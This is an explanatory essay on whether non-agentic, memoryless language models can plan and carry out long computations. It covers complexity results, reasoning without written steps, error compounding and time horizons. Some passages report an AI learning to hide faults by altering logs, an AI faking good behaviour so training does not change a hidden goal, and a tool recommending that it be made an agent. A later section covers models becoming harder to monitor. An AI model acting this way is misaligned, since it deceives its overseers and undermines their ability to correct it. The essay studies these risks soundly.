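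The network doesn't need to store the goal, because the program puts it into every prompt. The program also stores the plans and scores, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. Yet steps 2 to 5 together fit Yudkowsky's description of a search for an input with a high score. The network might also do some search within a forward pass, but the procedure doesn't depend on it. The commenter accepted that some search was necessary and thought GPT-3 already had the right kind, though not enough of it.

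The amount of search needed depends on how often the model writes a good plan. If one plan in a thousand would work, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 independent plans is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If only one in a million plans would work, the chance that a set of 1,000 includes one falls to about 0.1%. The system also has to identify the good plan. Suppose its rating step passes 90% of the plans that would work and 5% of those that wouldn't. If one plan in 1,000 is good, about 51 will pass on average, and a plan that passes has less than a 2% chance of being the good one. Breaking plans into steps can help by exposing weaknesses that are hard to see in a summary. A plan with 20 steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has only a 36% chance of succeeding as a whole if the steps are independent. But repeated checks by the same network may repeat the same mistake.

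In a reply to the sketch, one critic argued that GPT would be poor at rating new engineering ideas, and that a plan of this size would require many scientific discoveries, which take goal-directed investigation. The procedure indeed includes no testing. It selects plans that the model scores highly, but the score is only an estimate of what would happen in the world. If the estimate is systematically wrong, generating more plans will turn up more that score highly because of the error.

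People could partly meet this objection by running an experiment, putting the result into the prompt and starting the procedure again. The network would still be stateless and only answer questions, but the whole system would be investigating. Its success would depend partly on the people, and trials in which people follow a model's advice give some evidence about that. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of active science from the analysis of data that the AI had no part in producing, such as particle collider readings. He considered the analysis safer because the AI wouldn't have to work out which experiments to run, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only such analysis.

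Another reader called the procedure "weakly agentic" because it searches through options, but relatively few of them. This reader worried that if the best of a thousand plans was good enough to outdo people, it might also be good enough to be dangerous. The reader thought it mattered most whether the process that generated the plans was trying to deceive anyone. If it wasn't, people could add a step to check whether each plan is safe.

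### A perfect predictor

In a 2022 post about the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a "GPT-∞" that was exactly like GPT-3 except infinitely good at continuing a prompt. Someone gives it a prompt saying that what follows is a paper that completely solved the alignment problem, and the model writes the real solution. It seems to have performed a pivotal act simply by predicting text.

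Alexander then changed the prompt to introduce a list of the actions that a malevolent superintelligent AI took, starting from a description of the actual present. By the same assumption, GPT-∞ predicts every action correctly, so it must contain an accurate model of a malevolent agent. Connecting that model's output to the world would create the agent. Alexander took this connection to be what Yudkowsky meant by one line of shell command. He admitted that the situation was less bad than many others, because GPT-∞ isn't trying to add the line. As he understood it, Yudkowsky feared that further training might make the connection by accident, if acting like the agent earned more reward.

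Like Yudkowsky's argument about predicting text, the thought experiment shows that calling a system a predictor does not limit what it can do. It also shows that a system with no goals of its own can supply a plan for any goal a user names, including a terrible one.

It establishes less about real predictors, because "infinitely good at its job" can mean giving correct answers or predicting text accurately. GPT-3's job in training was to give high probability to the text that actually came next, so a perfect version would write a likely continuation, which may not be correct. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents claiming to solve alignment, 999 are mistaken or fictional and one is right. A perfect predictor of those documents would write a correct solution about once in 1,000 attempts and a mistaken or fictional one the rest of the time.

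The same applies to the malevolent AI. Nearly everything people have written about such an AI is fiction or speculation, so the most likely continuation is what a human writer would imagine it doing. To answer correctly, GPT-∞ would have to treat the prompt as a reliable report from a world where the event had happened, and then work out what followed. Training on a finite collection of human writing doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Developers can change the prompt or reward the model for correct answers, and both may help a great deal. But the result then depends on how well those methods work, so we can't infer it from the assumption of perfect prediction alone.

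### From tool to agent

A different argument is that a question-answering system would not stay one for long. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagined someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The best plans use those resources efficiently, and the AI itself is one of the most valuable. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. Armstrong thought this plan would look better the smarter the AI became.

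The plan wouldn't have to be so explicit. It might call for copying the AI's software into another program, or it might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. The AI could also become an agent indirectly, by getting people to always consult it and follow its advice.

One critic objected that a tool does nothing by default. If a user asks for a finite task and tells the tool to stop afterwards, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction. Someone in the same discussion pointed out in reply that stopping the current calculation doesn't limit what happens later. A tool can write a plan that recommends people turn the tool into an agent, then stop as instructed.

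The critic compared the tool to Google Maps, which does not give directions to Timbuktu when a user asks for Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps searches only over roads, so giving it control of the car is not among the options it considers. Armstrong's argument requires a planner that searches over everything its user could do, because that search will find options that involve the planner. A text predictor might suggest such options too, but only if they are likely to appear in a plan of the kind requested. Armstrong could construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, but he conceded that the real question was how far such a case would generalise.

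"Want" is also a strong word for this. The argument shows that a certain plan may come top of a list, but a person can still reject it. But the plan doesn't have to come from the AI. Another participant asked how anyone would prevent people from making a tool more like an agent one small, sensible-seeming step at a time. Gwern has made a related economic argument that agents will outcompete tools. So even if a system that only answers questions could be good enough for a task, people may use a different system.

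### Short-term aims in a chaotic world

The arguments so far assume that better long-term planning would be a great advantage. Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least some parts of science, but didn't expect it to gain a similar advantage at running a company or a country.

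They called a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own, like a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's income over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been tried. Their short-term AI could answer questions and also act, for example by driving a car or trading shares. They argued that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have short-term AI to help them. To illustrate this, they imagined two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

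Their main reason was chaos, in the sense that small uncertainties grow until prediction becomes useless. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates the point with pinball. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After n collisions, an initial error e has therefore grown to

e × 5ⁿ.

An error of 0.1 millimetres becomes more than 6 centimetres after four collisions. An observer with instruments a thousand times more precise can predict only about four more collisions. Barak and Edelman thought business and politics were similar, and that over months or years a brilliant forecaster would do little better than someone with a few sound rules of thumb.

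They also argued that long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the end of a 10-step task about 35% of the time, and of a 100-step task about 0.003% of the time. So they expected developers to rely on short-term training, such as predicting the next token, and saw no reason why this should consistently produce long-term goals.

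They used GPT-3 as an example. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" about ten times, another "blah" is very easy to predict. A model with the goal of making its own future text as predictable as possible might therefore write "blah" forever, even though the first few would score badly. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately and used text written by people.

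#### Can better planners gain an advantage?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that some important quantities don't become too noisy to predict. Resources and technology can keep growing for a long time, so a planner can aim for them without predicting every event along the way. Barak and Edelman answered that simple rules capture such steady trends well enough, and that the rest is mostly noise.

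Steering also needs less foresight than prediction. A sailor can't forecast the wind three weeks ahead but can reach port by adjusting the sails each day. AI Impacts notes that a pinball player can gain an advantage by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Chaos therefore limits elaborate plans made in advance much more than it limits a system that keeps observing and correcting. People with short-term AI can also observe and correct, though perhaps more slowly.

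Another reader argued that an AI with no advantage at complex long-term planning would make short, simple plans for things it was better at than people, such as breaking into many computers. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI won't take control, because Barak and Edelman themselves expected AI to surpass people at hacking. They could answer that the defenders would have equally good AI. The outcome would then depend on the balance between attack and defence, and we can infer little about that balance from chaos.

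Barak and Edelman also used data from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman reasoned that top executives should score much higher if processing information were the key to leadership. But companies also choose executives for experience, contacts and charm, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence always helps. In a reply to comments, Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

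#### Do short-term aims stay short-term?

The most detailed comment on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* was about training. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and judges it by what happens in the first hour after the code goes live. The AI may learn to hide faults, for example by altering the logs. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this and trains the AI against it. The AI may then learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually discover, which requires it to care about events weeks away. The commenter guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

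The same commenter described a second route, in which an AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to behave well so that further training would not change the goal. Its behaviour would look the same as that of a well-behaved AI without such a goal. The commenter put the chance of a serious problem that resisted simple fixes at 25%. Edelman found this scenario speculative but plausible. He pointed out that it would have to happen extremely consistently to show that only AIs with long-term goals could be powerful.

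In another exchange, Edelman and a commenter, Sam Marks, disagreed about whether an AI that writes a plan for maximising a company's long-term profit has a long-term goal. Marks considered the goal short-term, because the job ends when the plan is written, and developers could train the AI on plans written by people. Edelman at first called it long-term, because success depends on distant events. He later allowed that it might be a middle ground, since the reward depended on the plan's predicted consequences, not its actual ones.

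Developers can train for this middle ground. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described a method that rewards an AI for each step according to how good an overseer expects that step's long-term effects to be. The AI has no incentive to set up a larger reward for itself at a later step. Lindner said that this prevents schemes spread over several steps, such as tampering with the reward signal now to get more reward later. It doesn't stop the AI from seeking approval by bad means within a single step.

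The engineering agents of 2026 can work for days, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because several days of programming towards a testable result still count as short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition.

### Capability or safety?

We can separate the two kinds of disagreement by assuming that the question-answering system is perfectly honest, has no hidden aims and works only for people with good intentions. Any objection that remains is about capability.

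The doubts about the "GPT-N" procedure pass this test, because an honest, well-meaning model can still misjudge a new kind of machine or lack data from an experiment that hasn't been run. The dispute over chaos is also mostly about capability, since it concerns how much anyone can gain from better long-term planning. The question of whether Drexler's services can be combined without much human work is mostly about capability too.

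Yudkowsky's replies about the hypothetical planner are mainly about safety. But a planner that becomes dangerous when someone describes the real world to it must be able to make plans that work there. Yudkowsky also assumes, in his remark about the shell command, that the output is worth executing, and Armstrong assumes a tool that can already find the best plan. Anyone who accepts these warnings must therefore accept that a system can find a solution to a hard problem without acting for itself.

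A system can be dangerous without having goals. If the "GPT-N" procedure could design a working nanomachine, it could presumably also design a weapon for a user who asked for one, and the network would need no goals of its own to do either.

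## Does having no memory between calls limit what a model can compute?

A network that keeps nothing between calls can still carry out a long computation, because a program can feed the network's output back in as input. In principle, this lets a fixed language model compute anything an ordinary computer can, if the text can grow without limit. A model that has to answer without writing any steps is much more restricted, though models can now solve much harder problems this way than GPT-3 could.

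### Text as memory

Suppose that a function f takes a text and returns a text. If a program keeps applying f to its own output, then

s(t + 1) = f(s(t)),

where s(t) is the text after t steps. This is also the usual description of a machine with memory, in which a fixed rule turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. The function f remembers nothing, but the machine does, because the text is its state.

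To multiply 4,738 by 6 using long multiplication, a pupil multiplies the rightmost unused digit by 6 and adds the carry. The pupil then writes down the units and carries the tens.

| Step | Digits left | Carry | Answer so far | Calculation for the next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4738 | 0 | – | 8 × 6 + 0 = 48 |
| 1 | 473 | 4 | 8 | 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 |
| 2 | 47 | 2 | 28 | 7 × 6 + 2 = 44 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 428 | 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 |
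| 4 | none | 2 | 8428 | 0 × 6 + 2 = 2 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 28428 | finished |

Five strangers could complete a calculation correctly by each working out one new line from the rule and the line before. But if one of them forgot to write down the carry, the next would have no way to recover it. Similarly, GPT-3 can't recover the secret number in a guessing game if the number was never written down. Writing it in a part of the text that the player can't see fixes this.

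A language model adds to its text instead of replacing it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Here x is the prompt, f gives the next token, and the dot means adding that token to the end. After k steps, the text is the prompt followed by k new tokens. If the model uses those tokens to work through the problem before answering, they are called a chain of thought. If the program picks tokens at random, the next state is partly random.

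### What one forward pass can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

TC⁰ describes circuits made of very simple parts. Each part takes in yes-or-no signals and gives out one. It may check whether all, any, or more than half of its inputs are "yes", or it may reverse a single signal. A longer problem may use many more parts, but the longest chain of parts between the question and the answer must stay within the same fixed limit.

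Such circuits are good at work that divides into pieces. They can add, sort and multiply, so in theory long multiplication doesn't need written steps. A shell game with five cups is harder. A ball starts under one cup, the text lists a series of swaps, and the task is to find where the ball ends up. The obvious method is to follow the ball one swap at a time. Nobody has found a TC⁰ circuit that solves this for lists of every length. Most complexity theorists believe there isn't one, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a town of one-way streets.

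The theorem implies only that a network with a fixed number of layers will fail once the list of swaps is long enough. On a shorter list, a network could combine the first and second swaps into one rearrangement while also combining the third and fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,000 swaps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it could handle a long game if its weights were right.

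It also assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with the number of digits growing only as the logarithm of the text's length. Some older proofs of what neural networks can do relied on numbers more precise than any real network uses, so that a single weight could store a large amount of data.

### The value of written steps

The shell game is easy for a model that uses a chain of thought. The model writes down the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

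Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps help in general. If the input has n tokens and the model may write t(n) more before answering, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The left side means that anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, some transformer can do by writing about t tokens. The right side means that a transformer writing t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine with roughly t + log n cells of memory. It can also do no more than a Turing machine running for about t² + n² steps.

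The middle column of the table gives rough numbers of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Perhaps slightly more, but Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it helps |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the shell game |
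| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also the one-way streets |
| Any polynomial | 1,000 to some fixed power | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

P includes most of what people call efficient computation, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow. Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large network would probably be impractical. One million tokens already fills the context window of Claude Fable 5.1.

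The limits they give apply to ordinary transformers, but their proofs of what a transformer can do assume a slightly idealised one. Its attention weights certain earlier tokens equally, gives the rest no weight, and must exclude the current token. The network must also be able to rescale part of a list of numbers separately from the rest. A related result by Li and colleagues keeps the precision fixed, as it is on a real chip. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises that result as showing that a chain of thought lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

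### Simulating any computer

The context window also limits what a model can compute, because there are only finitely many ways to fill it. For GPT-3, which had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, the number is more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same window always leads to the same next window, so a long enough run must either stop or start repeating itself. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) makes the general point that a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

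Strictly speaking, a laptop is also a finite-state machine, because its memory is finite. In practice, a model with a finite context window loses access to earlier text. Long multiplication could still go on indefinitely, since each line replaces the one before. But a task that depends on more facts than the window can hold needs external storage, such as note files that a scaffold saves and reloads.

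Schuurmans showed that an outside memory removes the theoretical limit. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory it could read and write, and controlled the model with a set of prompts, without changing its weights. The combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as input. However, an ordinary program had to interpret the model's output, so how much of the computing the model did is arguable.

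In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) dealt with this objection by making the outside program much simpler. The program keeps a long string of symbols. At each step, it gives Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 2,027 rules and two neighbouring symbols from the string. The model replies with one or two symbols, and the program adds them to the end of the string and moves along by one place. The string works like a queue, so the program eventually reaches every symbol in it.

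The 2,027 rules reproduce a universal Turing machine with only 15 internal states. Schuurmans and colleagues turned off the randomness in Gemini's output and tested it on every rule, and it got them all right. Any longer computation repeats these same cases, so in principle Gemini could run any program.

Sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one. Without them, the string could never grow, and the system could do only computations that fit in the space of the original input. So the proof depends on unlimited storage outside the network. Schuurmans and colleagues call the language model "unaided", but something else has to hold the string and move along it, so the whole system is universal rather than the language model alone.

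It is also extremely slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated machine one place to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

calls to the model. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls for a single move.

A system can also be universal without having much knowledge or skill. The same paper proves that a simple table can simulate any Turing machine by listing, for each pair of symbols, the one or two symbols to write next, and nobody would expect such a table to understand chemistry. Gemini could run a program that designs nanomachines if somebody wrote the program and put it in the input, but writing it is the hard part. Computing also can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the text, such as which of a company's servers is out of date.

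Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture, which they call "admittedly extreme", that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal already, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They haven't been able to prove this or rule it out. If they are right, training adds nothing to what a model could compute in principle, but it greatly changes how the model responds to a question in English.

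### What training finds

Most theorems about transformers show that some setting of the weights can solve a problem. But developers set the weights by training, which may never reach that setting.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives an example of the gap. Suppose a model learns two made-up facts, that Dora works for a company called Halvex and that Halvex has its head office in Turku. To name the city where Dora's employer is based, the model has to look up one fact and use it to find the other. The experimenters taught models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, made-up facts like these and asked them to answer without writing any steps. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but could succeed when one was real.

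Two look-ups shouldn't need many layers, so a lack of depth probably didn't cause the failure. The extra training may have stored the new facts in a form that worked for a direct question but not for the second of two chained look-ups. Whatever the cause, no one could have predicted the failure from a proof that a transformer can do two look-ups.

Theorists have also begun to study training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is about what a transformer can learn, including whether its reasoning carries over to longer problems. But the universality proofs require every step to be correct, and trained models make occasional mistakes, which can build up over a long run.

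### Problems solved without writing

A 2022 story about AI risk, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, includes a guess that one forward pass of a hypothetical language model with "a depth of a few thousand" could fit at most roughly ten seconds of coherent human thought. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so if the guess scales with the number of layers, the limit for one of its passes was less than a second.

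In the story, this limit doesn't make the model safe. Someone asks it for a better way to get paperclips, and it replies with a short program that calls the model again to list ideas, then calls it once for each idea to write the code. No single call needs more than ten seconds of thought, but together the calls can do far more than one call could.

Experiments have since tested how much models can do without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that chain facts together and required them to answer immediately. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

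| Model | Two-fact chains correct | Three-fact chains correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at about chance level. Gemini's scores are a little less certain than the others because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt started the answer for it and marked the response wrong if it returned any reasoning, but he thought there was a small possibility that some reasoning went unreported.

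Models did better when they had to add up several separate facts than when they had to follow a chain in which each fact depended on the last. This fits the theory, since a network can look up separate facts in parallel, though Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference. When he put the relevant facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 got all the two- and three-step chains right, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It seems that much of the difficulty was in recalling the facts.

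Adding meaningless text also helped the best models. Counting from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-fact chains, and from 18% to 34% on three-fact chains. The added numbers were the same for every question, so they couldn't record a result as a chain of thought does. They gave the network more positions to compute in, but no more layers.

One forecast underestimated these abilities. In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. His test question was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead). Gemini got this right 80% of the time, and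 Opus 4.5 never did.

The improvement in mathematics is larger and more recent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

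Such figures depend heavily on the method. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length, in human working time, at which Astra has a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. Four versions of the analysis gave median estimates from 23 minutes to 12.5 hours. For the version with the highest estimate, the 95% interval ran from 35 minutes to 1,157 hours. Astra's success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer that it is hard to tell where it drops below 50%. The estimates for 80% success range only from 43 seconds to 1.5 minutes.

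If these times are taken literally, the story's guess of ten seconds was too low, at least for problems like these. Forty minutes is 240 times as long, and even 43 seconds is more than four times as long. But the time a person takes is a poor measure of how many steps a network can take in a row. A student may spend half of the 40 minutes on arithmetic that the network does in parallel, or on looking for a trick that appeared many times in the network's training.

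Astra may also differ from GPT-3 in how a forward pass works. GPT-3 sends its numbers through each layer once. A looped transformer sends them through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights, according to the technology site Sify. The researcher Sebastian Raschka examined reports that Astra uses this method, also called recurrent depth, but warned against assuming that it explains Astra's hidden reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI does use recurrent depth, but attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general capability.

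A network that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit would apply to it too. If the number of loops could grow with the length of the problem, the limit would no longer hold, and a network with suitable weights could follow the ball through a list of any length without writing anything down.

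## Can a model keep to one aim over thousands of steps?

A language model can in principle carry out any computation if it writes down its steps and gets every one right. But real models sometimes make mistakes, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that these mistakes doom them to fail at long tasks.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then n steps succeed with probability

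pⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. LeCun applied the same reasoning to tokens in his slides for a seminar at New York University. PPC Land, a news site, quotes his formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct, (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The slide includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

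The formula is valid, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions it depends on: the chance of an error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Recovery makes a large difference. A model may notice a mistake when it rereads its work, a compiler may reject a faulty program, or a person may step in. If such checks repair a share c of the errors, the chance of success becomes

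(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

If nine in ten errors are repaired, a task can be ten times as long with the same chance of success. But that chance still falls as the task gets longer, so a task of a million steps needs far better checks than one of a hundred.

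The table also assumes independence, and the formula can be wrong in either direction when that assumption fails. A model might misread its instructions in one run out of 100, get every step of that run wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its average error rate per step would be 1%, but 99% of its runs would be perfect, far more than the formula predicts. If the checks tend to miss the same mistakes the model does, the formula overestimates the success rate.

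Errors could also become more frequent as a run goes on. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter of LeCun's argument who expected this. The supporter reasoned that a model learns from human writing, but each token it generates takes the text slightly further from anything a human would have written. The model would then have to continue a kind of text it never trained on.

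### Carrying out a long plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors do become more frequent. They wanted to measure only how reliably a model carries out a plan, so they gave it the plan and all the knowledge it needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

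All but the two smallest models got nearly every first step right. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive job with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to vary how many of the model's previous answers were wrong. Even when all of them were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. When more of them were wrong, accuracy fell further. Length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the previous answers were right, but earlier mistakes still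 made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes "self-conditioning". A network trained to continue text will tend to continue a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

This effect, which LeCun's supporters could take as confirmation, disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write a chain of thought before each answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that developers had trained these versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The other is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns helped the other models too. Statelessness is an advantage here because a mistake no longer affects the network once a program leaves it out of the prompt.

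In a second test, each model received many words at once and had to give their sum. The experimenters measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate, its result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add parts of a list separately and then combine the totals, so not every step depended on the one before it.

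The "illusion" in the paper's title comes from turning LeCun's formula around. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

By the same formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible, even if they would look negligible on a test of single steps, as the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would.

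### A million steps without a mistake

Even a model that makes only one error in 10,000 steps would almost certainly fail a task of a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a task of that length by checking every step.

One test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one run did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

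Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, work out one move per call. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which the program put into the next prompt. For each move, the program collected answers until one had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

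If a vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of three reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The whole solution then has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. A lead of two would give only a 35% chance. Without voting, the chance would be a decimal point followed by more than 450 zeros.

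The system solved the puzzle without an error, but the votes were not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. This happened most when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, so the rule for discarding suspect answers may have been essential.

Voting also needs small steps. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on the sum of a whole list, which barely increased the length of list that a model could add up. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each vote, because two long answers will rarely match exactly.

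Each call in this system aimed only at the next move. A million separate calls worked towards the same result because the prompt contained the strategy and a program passed the position from one call to the next. This is a strong reply to LeCun's argument, but only for carrying out instructions. The experimenters supplied the strategy, although models usually proposed the same one when asked. The whole state of the puzzle also fits in a few lines, and nobody can describe a business or a laboratory that briefly.

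### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested a less tidy task, running a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Backlund and Petersson chose a job with a great many easy decisions so that they could measure long-term coherence separately from other abilities. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that this coherence was what AI still lacked before it could do most remote work. A run could use more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits into a context window.

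The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or become absorbed in something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. The failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause. Self-conditioning may have contributed, since an agent that has written several pages about an imaginary crisis is likely to keep writing about it.

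These tests used models from early 2025 or before. Since then, agents have become able to do much longer tasks.

### Time horizons

The best-known record of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
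2. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the results. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

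In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates for two Claude models in the months between these reports.

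| METR's report | Model | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
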